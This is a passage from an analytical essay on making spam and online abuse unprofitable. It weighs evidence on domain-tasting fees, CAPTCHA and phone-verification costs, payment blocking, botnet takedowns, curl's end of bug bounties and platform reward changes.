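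The practical objections were probably more important. *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on John Levine's blog about email policy, points out that PayPal then handled about 500,000 payments a day. If one email in a hundred carried a bond, the system would need to handle roughly a thousand times as many. It would also have to check and reject the fake bonds that spammers would attach. Two dollars would be trivial to an American but a large part of a week's spending money for someone at an internet café in Ghana, who might not have a bank account. Criminals could also trick people into writing to them and keep the bonds.

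Lim (2008) raised the problem of hijacked computers in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, and Rao and Reiley feared that spammers would take over accounts and make them send paid messages to the spammers themselves. Owners would notice this theft more easily than stolen computing time, because their balances would run out. But it would also give spammers cash directly, which stolen computing time did not.

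Levine added that bonds would need a reliable way to establish who had sent an email. Once email had that, providers could block senders with a bad reputation without building a payment system, which is roughly what they did.

### Ending free trials of web addresses

The clearest success was against a practice known as domain tasting. A buyer who registered a web address ending in .com or .net could return it within five days for a full refund. By 2006, speculators were registering addresses by the million, filling them with ads, and counting the visitors, most of whom had mistyped something or followed an old link. The speculators returned the addresses that earned too little to justify the annual fee, which according to CircleID's *ICANN Sets the Schedule to Kill Domain Tasting* (2008) was 99.9% of them. The practice also kept good addresses away from people who wanted to use them.

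ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, charged for the refunds. Registrars, the companies that sell addresses, could still each return up to 50 addresses a month or 10% of their net new registrations, whichever was greater, for free. They had to pay 20 cents for each return above that limit from July 2008, and a permanent policy raised the fee to at least $6.75 from April 2009. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the results.

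| Month | Cost of each return above the limit | Addresses returned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Nothing | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | 58,218 |

A 20-cent fee cut returns by 84% in a month. A speculator who kept one address in a thousand had to pay about $200 in fees to find it, and few addresses were worth that. At $6.75, the same search would cost more than $6,700. ICANN's figures skip the months in between, so some of the later fall may have happened under the 20-cent fee.

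The fees had little effect on honest registrars. A registrar that sold 1,000 addresses and had 50 returned because of spelling mistakes paid nothing, while one with 300 returns paid $46 under the first fee and $1,552.50 under the second.

A small amount of tasting moved to other address endings. Three endings, .aero, .asia and .mobi, adopted the higher fee a month late. Returns of .mobi addresses rose from 587 in July to 5,007 in April, which ICANN attributed to the delay, but this was still far below the 15.7 million .com addresses returned in June 2008. ICANN's figures don't cover national endings such as .de, so they could miss some displacement. They also stop after ten months, but the policy is still in force, and tasting on the old scale would cost more than $100 million a month in fees.

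The fee ended one business, but other abuse of web addresses continues. A scammer who needs a web address for a fake parcel company can buy one for a year, often for a few dollars.

### The price of a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as typing distorted letters, that a website uses to check that a visitor is human. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied CAPTCHAs as a cost to the operator. Over five months, they bought solutions from eight of the companies that sold them in bulk. They also signed up as workers and interviewed the owner of one company, "Mr. E".

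When a spammer's software reached a CAPTCHA, it sent the picture to a CAPTCHA-solving company, which passed it to a worker, often in Asia. The median response time was 14 seconds, and at most of the companies 86% to 89% of answers were correct. Advertised pay for workers fell from as much as $10 per thousand solutions in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010 as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Spammers commonly paid $1 or $2 per thousand.

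CAPTCHAs are a poor way to raise operators' costs because they cost honest users more. If an honest user needs ten seconds to solve one and values her time at $20 an hour, it costs her more than five cents, while the operator pays a fifth of a cent at most. Honest users face the test only occasionally, but it can still put them off signing up. Rao and Reiley describe how operators have also obtained solutions for free by passing the puzzles to visitors of a pornography site, who had to solve one before seeing a picture.

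Motoyama and colleagues did not measure how much spam CAPTCHAs prevented, but other evidence suggests that plenty still got through. In 2011 Yahoo received about 2.5 million new sign-ups a day, and its staff closed a quarter of them immediately and another quarter within a week. CAPTCHAs stopped people for whom an account was worth less than a tenth of a cent, such as vandals with no budget, but not commercial spammers.

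In 2010, software was not yet a cheaper way to solve CAPTCHAs. Spam operators usually create new messages that defenders have to recognise, but with CAPTCHAs the defender creates the puzzles and the operator has the harder task of recognising them. One program solved 30% of puzzles from an older version of Google's reCAPTCHA and 18% from the version in use when news of the program appeared in December 2009. Google had changed reCAPTCHA again by late January 2010.

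Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a new solver cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time. If human workers were paid 50 cents per thousand puzzles solved, the solver would need 65 million attempts to recover its cost, and the website would probably change the puzzle before then. Mr. E had tried solving software and called it "a big waste of time".

AI has since given solvers the advantage. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich solved every picture puzzle they encountered in one version of reCAPTCHA, using a freely available image-recognition model they had trained on labelled pictures. A general AI model that can read images doesn't need retraining for each new puzzle, so changing the design no longer costs the solver $10,000.

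Software that solves CAPTCHAs has little effect on operators' total costs, because human solvers were already very cheap. F5's *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver* reports that one service charged 75 cents per thousand traditional puzzles and $2.99 per thousand reCAPTCHAs. At those prices, even a free solver would save an operator at most a third of a cent per account. The software matters more to honest users, who now have to complete a test that many bots can pass.

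### Phone numbers and SIM farms

Phone verification raises an operator's costs because phone numbers are scarcer than CAPTCHA solutions. In 2014, sellers charged $5 to $8 for a thousand Mail.ru or Yahoo email accounts, which they could open by solving CAPTCHAs. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much. Honest users pay almost nothing extra because they already have phones.

In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), several of them at Google, studied what happened when operators got around this cost. They tracked prices at 14 sellers and bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven of them. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. The researchers also examined 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had closed for abuse.

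During the study, the market price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Sellers had found free internet-calling services that gave a phone number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. By reusing the numbers, they could verify as many as 25 accounts for each CAPTCHA. CAPTCHA solutions cost 70 cents per thousand, so verification cost less than a hundredth of a cent per account, compared with the usual price of about 20 cents to receive a code on a real SIM card. Accounts verified this way made up 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

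Refusing every carrier that operators used would have shut out many legitimate users. Only 41% of the accounts verified through the most abused carrier, an American internet-calling company, were good, but the share was 91% to 99% at the next seven carriers. In January, Google blocked the numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also allowed only one account per number for other internet-calling numbers and for some Indian and Indonesian carriers, so most honest customers of those carriers could still verify an account.

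Google's change returned the price to its earlier level but did not raise it further. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts, and 12% used the most abused carrier, down from 80%. Some used internet-calling services the team had not seen before, so part of the abuse had moved to other services. The study doesn't report how many fake accounts existed before and after the change. A decade later, verifying an American account cost an average of 26 cents, so the charge has lasted but hasn't grown much.

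The team's method of tracking black-market prices is useful because Google knew which fake accounts it had caught, but not how many it had missed. A falling price was a sign that a defence had stopped working.

Britain is trying to make the phone numbers scarcer by banning SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards and can send thousands of texts or receive verification codes. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess or supply one without a legitimate reason. The Act became law on 29 April, and the government had said the ban would start six months later. Courts in England and Wales can set a fine of any size, while in Scotland and Northern Ireland the fine is £5,000. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* covers the offences and the legitimate uses of multiple SIM devices.

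Police have also started finding SIM farms. Baldock (2026), in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, reports that the mobile network shared intelligence with the National Crime Agency in a trial that helped locate and disrupt several operations. The City of London Police took part too, according to Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*.

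It is too early for figures on the ban, but Russia's experience suggests where displacement could happen. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025. The University of Cambridge reports that sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. A British ban could likewise make British numbers more expensive without making fake accounts scarce on Facebook, where an account from any country will do. It should matter more for scams that need a British number, though The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* reports doubts about this too, because many scam calls are thought to come from abroad.

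In July 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom announced rules that require mobile networks to limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send and to block known scam numbers and links, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. *Ofcom Introduce New UK Rules to Tackle Mobile Messaging Scams* (Jackson, 2026) also covers the rules.

A volume limit works best together with fast detection. Suppose a SIM card costs $5 and may send 50 texts a day. If the network takes two days to spot the scam, the operator sends 100 texts and earns six cents on each, as in the parcel-fee example. If it takes one day, he sends 50 texts and earns one cent on each. Few people send 50 texts in a day from a pay-as-you-go phone, so the limit affects almost no one but operators, though a small sports club that texts all its members might hit it.

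The Home Office (2026) reported in November that the government and the networks had blocked billions of scam calls and messages. Like Meta's count of removed scam ads, that total doesn't show how many got through.

### Proving who sent a message

Sender authentication makes it harder to forge a sender's address. Email was designed without a way to check that the "from" address is genuine. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their email, so that the receiving provider can confirm which web domain it came from. Google applies its full rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users. Those senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click and keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%.

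Google later said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This is a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't measure abuse. Some of the fall probably came from newsletters whose senders had since set up authentication properly, and spammers can authenticate newly bought domains. The complaint limit would also miss the earlier scam, because only one recipient in 500 (0.2%) reported it.

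Authentication helps by tying a sender's reputation to his domain. A spammer who can't forge a bank's domain has to use his own, which becomes useless to him once a provider recognises the spam. Like the phone number in the parcel-fee scam, the domain is a cost he has to spread over a limited number of messages. Spammers can avoid this cost by sending from a hijacked mailbox, because its email carries a valid signature and its owner's good reputation.

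Phone calls had the same weakness. American law required large carriers to start signing calls by the end of June 2021, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's carrier attaches a digital signature showing how confident the carrier is that the caller may use the number shown, and the recipient's carrier checks the signature. The signature can get lost when a call crosses an older part of the phone network.

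The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that there were about 50 billion robocalls, or automated calls, in the United States in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls such as appointment reminders, so the number of scam calls may have fallen. But an operator who can no longer display a false number can rent real ones in bulk and have his calls signed. Investigators can use the signature to identify the carrier that let the call in, but somebody then has to punish that carrier or the caller.

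### Who can pass the cost on

These charges held up best when they fell on the operator, or on a company that could bill the operator, and no one else could pay them instead.

| Charge | Whom the operator can make pay instead | What AI agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Owners of hijacked computers | Very little |
| Refundable deposit | Owners of hijacked accounts, until the money runs out | Easier to decide which deposits to return |
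| Fee for returned web addresses | Nobody, because the registrar has a contract and gets a bill | Nothing |
| CAPTCHA | Poorly paid workers, or visitors to another website | Software can do the work |
| Phone number | Free calling services, until platforms block them | Nothing, apart from longer use of each number |
| Authentication | Owners of hijacked mailboxes | Nothing |

Domain tasting was unusually easy to deter with a fee. Every registrar already had an account with the companies that run .com and the other endings, so ICANN could add the fee to an existing bill. Speculators also earned too little on each address to cover the 20 cents. Email had no such billing system, and anyone with an internet connection could send it.

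Agents weaken a charge most when it depends on a task that only people could do, as the CAPTCHA did. But they can also offset an unavoidable charge by raising what each message earns. Suppose an agent answers questions from people who doubt the parcel notice and doubles the share who pay. Each text then brings in 24 cents. The extra seven-cent charge that would have ruined the scam now leaves a profit of about 11 cents, minus the small cost of the conversations. A charge that used to be high enough may therefore have to rise, and honest senders would pay the higher charge too.

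Honest people's agents cause a different problem, because most volume limits assume that the sender is a person. An assistant that asks forty plumbers for a quote in one minute behaves much like a spammer. A deposit would suit it better than a limit, since plumbers who want the work would return the money. Their own assistants could decide which deposits to return, sparing the plumbers the work that would have made bonds a chore in 2006. Levine's warning about fraud would still apply, because an operator could advertise forty plumbers who don't exist and keep every deposit.

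## Cutting off the operator's income

Charges for messages and accounts raise an operator's costs. The other way to make abuse unprofitable is to reduce his income, either by blocking his payments or by getting whoever pays him to stop. This can affect every channel at once. If a pill seller finds customers through email, search spam and social media, a better email filter stops only some of the email, but a shop that can't take cards loses most of its customers, whichever channel they came from.

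Operators also find it harder to replace a way of collecting money than a way of sending messages. A company that rents out servers loses little if a customer turns out to be a criminal. But a bank that lets a shop accept cards has to repay the shop's customers if the shop takes their money and disappears. The bank therefore has a reason to check the shop first, and many banks refuse risky types of business.

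### From a spam email to a bank in Baku

On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a web address registered in Russia and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a server in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and a supplier in India posted the pills, which arrived ten days later. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this route and many others to find out which part would be hardest for sellers to replace.

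From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam, using feeds from anti-spam companies and other partners as well as bots they ran themselves. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped the shops that looked alike. They focused on shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, which accounted for 38% of the links and belonged to just 45 affiliate programmes.

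The researchers then tried to buy from the shops 120 times, using a new prepaid Visa card for each order. The card issuer approved 76 orders, and 56 of them went through to final payment. All but seven of the paid orders arrived. The issuer's records also showed which bank had collected the money for each shop.

| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
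| Web address | One Russian registrar supplied almost 40% | Under $1 in bulk, from one of about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted about 10% | As little as $30 a month, from thousands of providers |
| Goods | 13 suppliers filled the researchers' orders | Probably little, as suppliers seem plentiful |
| Bank | Three banks served over 95% | Days or weeks, and a bank willing to take the risk |

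The concentration figures alone can mislead, because registrars were fairly concentrated too, yet a seller could have replaced one in a few minutes for a dollar. Banks were both concentrated and slow to replace. In the four months after the main study, many programmes changed banks, but nearly all moved to one that the researchers had already seen, and only one new bank appeared.

The programmes using those three banks accounted for over 95% of the spam advertising these goods, which is not a measure of their share of sales. The researchers assumed that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, and their purchases supported this with two exceptions. They paid only with Visa.

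Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain kinds of online card payment to the banks their study had identified. Test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could find new banks. American card issuers had already done something similar with online gambling.

### Complaints against sellers' accounts

Brand owners and card networks chose a narrower method, targeting individual sellers' accounts. A drug or software company would buy its own product from a suspicious shop and send the evidence to the card network. The network would identify the shop's bank and tell it to act or face a fine. In June 2011 Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and increased its fines.

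In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested how well this worked. They followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes over two years and attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

When a bank closes an operator's account, the operator may also lose the money the bank has held back. Banks commonly hold 10% of a high-risk seller's income for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, so a programme that sells $1 million of pills a month can have up to $600,000 held at its bank. McCoy and colleagues say the sum often exceeded $1 million. By comparison, at the prices Levchenko and colleagues quote, a million infected computers in Asia would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

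The researchers looked at what happened the next time they ordered from a programme that had stopped using an account.

| Next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No known complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Paid through another bank | 69% | 45% |
| No later order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but they put few additional sellers out of business. Of the 32 pharmacy accounts that drew complaints, four were followed by no further successful orders, a smaller share than among accounts without complaints. The comparison is imperfect because some of the accounts without complaints had probably closed under pressure too. Still, a single complaint seems to impose a large, irregular cost on a seller rather than shut it down.

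Software sellers fared much worse. From November 2011 one large software company complained about every programme it could find, and about each new account the programmes opened. Banks had little to gain from a client whose next account would also be in trouble within weeks. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote one member of a Russian-speaking forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. Some programmes announced they were closing until they could find another bank. Others spread their payments over 11 new banks, and the researchers' orders failed far more often than before.

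Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. They went on selling other brands' software, because only a brand's owner could complain about its products. Some pharmacies similarly replaced Viagra with the same drug under its generic name, which customers might not recognise.

Sellers also tried to screen out test purchasers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned some customers to check their orders, and others asked for a driving licence or prescription. These checks lost them real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed.

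A third response was to lie to the card network. Each card payment carries a code for the type of shop. In 2010, nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the right code, but by mid-2012 about 70% were disguised as groceries, cosmetics or something else. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Disguised accounts were easier to shut down, because banks often closed them as soon as they discovered the false code, and anyone could report them.

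The purchases continued for about eight months after the software campaign began, and the software sellers had not recovered by the end of that time. Pharmacies were still selling, though with more trouble. "Visa is burning us with napalm," one of their affiliates wrote in March 2012. McCoy and colleagues found damage to the sellers' business but didn't measure how much spam people received.

### Switching off botnets

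Spam volumes are easier to track after a botnet loses its servers. On 11 November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after Brian Krebs of *The Washington Post* and others presented evidence about its customers. Six botnets lost their control servers. World spam immediately fell by 50% to 75%, according to *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009), which reported in February 2009 that the lull was over. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that spam had returned to its previous level, although fewer machines were sending it.

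The fall in spam was also less useful than it looked. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) studied seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped sharply, but some of the provider's simple detection methods caught a smaller share of what remained. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reported that the benefit varied between recipients. People whose provider had already been blocking the spam that disappeared would have noticed little difference.

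According to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*, McColo had hosted the control servers of the Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock botnets. The shutdown left the computers in those botnets infected, so the operators needed only to regain control of them. McColo briefly got back online a few days later, which gave Rustock's operators time to direct their machines to new servers. Both Mega-D and Rustock were sending spam again when Levchenko and colleagues collected their data nearly two years later.

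Microsoft went further against Rustock in March 2011. It obtained a court order, and US marshals helped it seize the control servers from hosting companies in seven American cities. It also worked to block the web addresses that infected machines would try next. The security company Symantec estimated that Rustock had been sending almost 14 billion emails a day and that world spam fell by about a third when it stopped. By June, Microsoft counted fewer than half as many infected machines as in March. That November, Symantec reported that spam made up 70.5% of email, its lowest share since the McColo shutdown.

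The fall after Rustock lasted much longer than the fall after McColo, probably partly because Microsoft's operation was more thorough, but spammers' income was also shrinking. SpamIt, a programme that paid spammers to advertise pharmacies, had closed in the autumn of 2010. A Latvian bank that served several pharmacy programmes closed nearly all their accounts in February 2011, and Visa's stricter rules followed in June. Spammers have less reason to rebuild a botnet when there are fewer shops to pay for its emails. Symantec also thought that spammers were moving to social media, so some of the missing email spam may have moved there.

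### curl stops paying for bug reports

Payers can stop paying in response to abuse. Advertisers did this when they excluded made-for-advertising sites, and organisations that offer rewards to the public can withdraw them. A search engine can instead demote a spam site, which takes away its visitors.

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026). From April 2019, anyone who found a security flaw in curl could earn a reward, paid mostly by a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty. The scheme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, an average of about $1,150 each.

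In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described a real flaw. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that an AI model had invented. The rewards could still make this worthwhile, because if an AI-written report costs 50 cents, one success in 2,300 reports covers the cost. Stenberg and his colleagues had to read every report, and some took a long time to disprove.

The curl project tried other measures first. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports nobody admitted to it. Banned reporters could return with a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for bug reports and moved them from HackerOne, a site for bug-reporting programs, to the code-hosting site GitHub.

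By 25 February the flood of reports had "dried out substantially", Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026), though he warned that the change of website might explain part of this. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and soon had a different problem because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, though 15% to 16% were now real, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI.

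Ending the rewards seems to have discouraged people from submitting invented flaws, but it doesn't fully explain the change. AI tools also got much better at finding real flaws. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change, which curl's decision could not have caused. Money doesn't fully explain the earlier flood either, since HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at other projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails.

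The total number of reports did not fall for long. During one week in October, curl received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The people sending them may want experience or public credit, neither of which curl can easily withhold. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if curl refuses to list a genuine flaw in the public register, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it. From 26 October, the project therefore asked people to report minor flaws in public, where more volunteers could help. It also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time.

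### X bans apps that pay for posts

In X's case, the payers were outside the platform. Apps known as "InfoFi" tracked posts about cryptocurrency projects and rewarded people whose posts attracted attention. Social Media Today reports that members earned tokens and other perks for spreading a project's messages. On 15 January 2026, X barred such apps from its API, the connection through which outside software reads and writes posts. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, predicting an improvement "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

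X couldn't stop a cryptocurrency project from handing out tokens, but it could block apps from seeing the posts they needed to decide whom to pay. Two of the best-known schemes, Kaito's Yaps and Cookie DAO's Snaps, closed immediately, according to the OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026).

The only available figure on spam comes from before the ban. Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* reports that bots wrote 7.75 million posts about cryptocurrency on 9 January, a rise of 1,224%, which implies a usual level of about 585,000 a day. It attributes the rise to the reward schemes. A one-day peak would probably have subsided even without the ban.

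Some of the activity was likely to move to other platforms. Bier offered to help the apps' developers move to the rival networks Threads and Bluesky, and Kaito announced a new marketing service that would also cover YouTube and TikTok. The new service chooses which creators to work with, so it may attract fewer bots than an open leaderboard did.

### Creator payments on Facebook and YouTube

YouTube gives channels in its Partner Program 55% of the ad income from ordinary videos, and Facebook pays creators in its monetization scheme according to how well their posts perform. An operator who makes videos with AI for a few cents each can therefore earn money from the platform without selling anything.

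Both companies changed their rules in July 2025. YouTube changed the name of its rule against "repetitious" content to refer to "inauthentic" content, and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. It called the change minor because such videos had never qualified for payment. Facebook's owner, Meta, said accounts that repeatedly reused other people's material would temporarily lose their payments and would reach fewer people. Neither rule forbids AI, and Meta's targets copying, so an operator who posts only new AI images might not break it.

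There appear to be no public figures comparing the amount of mass-produced content, or the money paid for it, before and after either change. Meta said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam and fake engagement in the first half of 2025, but that was before the new rule, and the figure doesn't show how many remained. The closest evidence for YouTube is a late 2025 survey by Kapwing, which makes video-editing software. Of 15,000 leading channels, it found 278 that consisted entirely of AI slop, and it estimated their income at $117 million a year. Kapwing had no earlier count for comparison. It also inferred the income from views, so the estimate may include channels that YouTube had already stopped paying.

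Even a strictly enforced rule removes only one source of income. Suppose a channel's short videos get a million views a month and YouTube pays five cents per thousand, or $50. The owner also links to a slideshow like the one described earlier, which earned $60 in ad income per thousand visits. If one view in 1,000 leads to a visit, the owner makes $60 a month from the slideshow even if YouTube pays him nothing. To stop that, YouTube would also have to show his videos to fewer people or remove the link.

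### When there is no payment to block

Cryptocurrency removes the bank that card networks could pressure. The money goes straight from the payer to the operator, and nobody can reverse the payment. Sellers of pirated software tried Bitcoin in 2012 without success, probably because few of their customers had any. Customers also tend to give up if paying is awkward. Victims of investment fraud are more persistent because they expect to get rich, and fraudsters guide them through buying the coins. An AI agent could give the same help for a few cents, which might make cryptocurrency practical for smaller frauds too.

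Operators still need to turn most of their coins into ordinary money. Exchanges that check their customers' identity can refuse to do this, and companies that issue coins tied to the dollar can freeze them. In October 2025, American prosecutors moved to confiscate about $15 billion in Bitcoin that they linked to scam compounds in Cambodia. But many payments are hard to follow. In the study of fake engagement, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could fully trace only four of the ten payments it examined. Launderers can also switch marketplaces. In May 2025, Telegram closed Huione Guarantee, a marketplace where launderers sold their services to scammers, and the tracing company Elliptic soon reported that much of the trade had shifted to a rival. Investigators can still follow the money, but they may have to do it case by case.

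Political clients are a harder problem because they expect to spend money, not earn it. Cutting off a supplier's commercial income could still raise the price these clients pay. If a fake-engagement provider spreads the cost of its accounts over ten customers and the nine commercial ones leave, the remaining customer may have to pay ten times as much. At the prices NATO's researchers paid, a €252 order would then cost €2,520, which a small local campaign would notice but a government would not. A government that employs its own staff has no supplier to cut off. Detecting and closing the accounts works the same way whatever the client's motive.

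Blocking payments is harder to justify when the operator's product is lawful. Levchenko and colleagues noted that herbal products, which made up a good part of the spam they studied, are largely unregulated, so there is less legal basis for blocking payments for them than for pirated software. They also doubted whether selling the other goods was illegal in every country where the banks operated. A card network has even less reason to object to a firm that sends unwanted emails about good bookkeeping software. Customers can stop buying from the firm and a regulator can punish it for the emails, but a bank that closed its account would be cutting off a business whose product and payments were legitimate.

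### What honest people lose

A complaint based on a test purchase affects one shop and includes proof of what it sold. Blocking a whole category of payments to a bank is faster but much less precise. If a bank serves 200 online pharmacies and 20 of them advertise by spam, blocking them all would cut off nine pharmacies that don't spam for every one that does. It would also affect customers who had found a cheaper source of a medicine, though they had little assurance about what was in the pills.

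Honest sellers can't easily find another bank either. If a small online pharmacy sells $50,000 a month and its bank holds back 10% for six months, a mistaken closure could stop its sales and tie up $30,000. Payment companies can also use this power for reasons other than fraud. In July 2025, the games site itch.io hid its adult games from search after pressure from payment companies, and creators whose games were legal lost much of their audience. Before banks use payment blocks more widely, sellers should at least get a reason, a quick appeal, and their money back if the bank was wrong.

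Withdrawing a reward is usually gentler, because people can still report a flaw or post a video. But people who earned the reward fairly lose it too. On X, the ban ended payments to people who wrote their own posts as well as to bots. A YouTube creator who uses a synthetic voice because of a speech disability could lose her income if a reviewer mistook her channel for a mass-produced one.

Honest researchers lost about $15,000 a year between them when curl stopped paying for reports. There is no sign that real reports dried up, since the project had thirteen confirmed flaws awaiting publication in late October, but better AI tools may have hidden any loss of skilled people. Stenberg rejected charging a fee for each report because international payments would create more work and deter some people with genuine findings. curl could instead have kept paying only researchers who had already found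 real flaws. That would have protected most of the people who had earned the rewards, but newcomers would have gone unpaid for their first genuine discovery.
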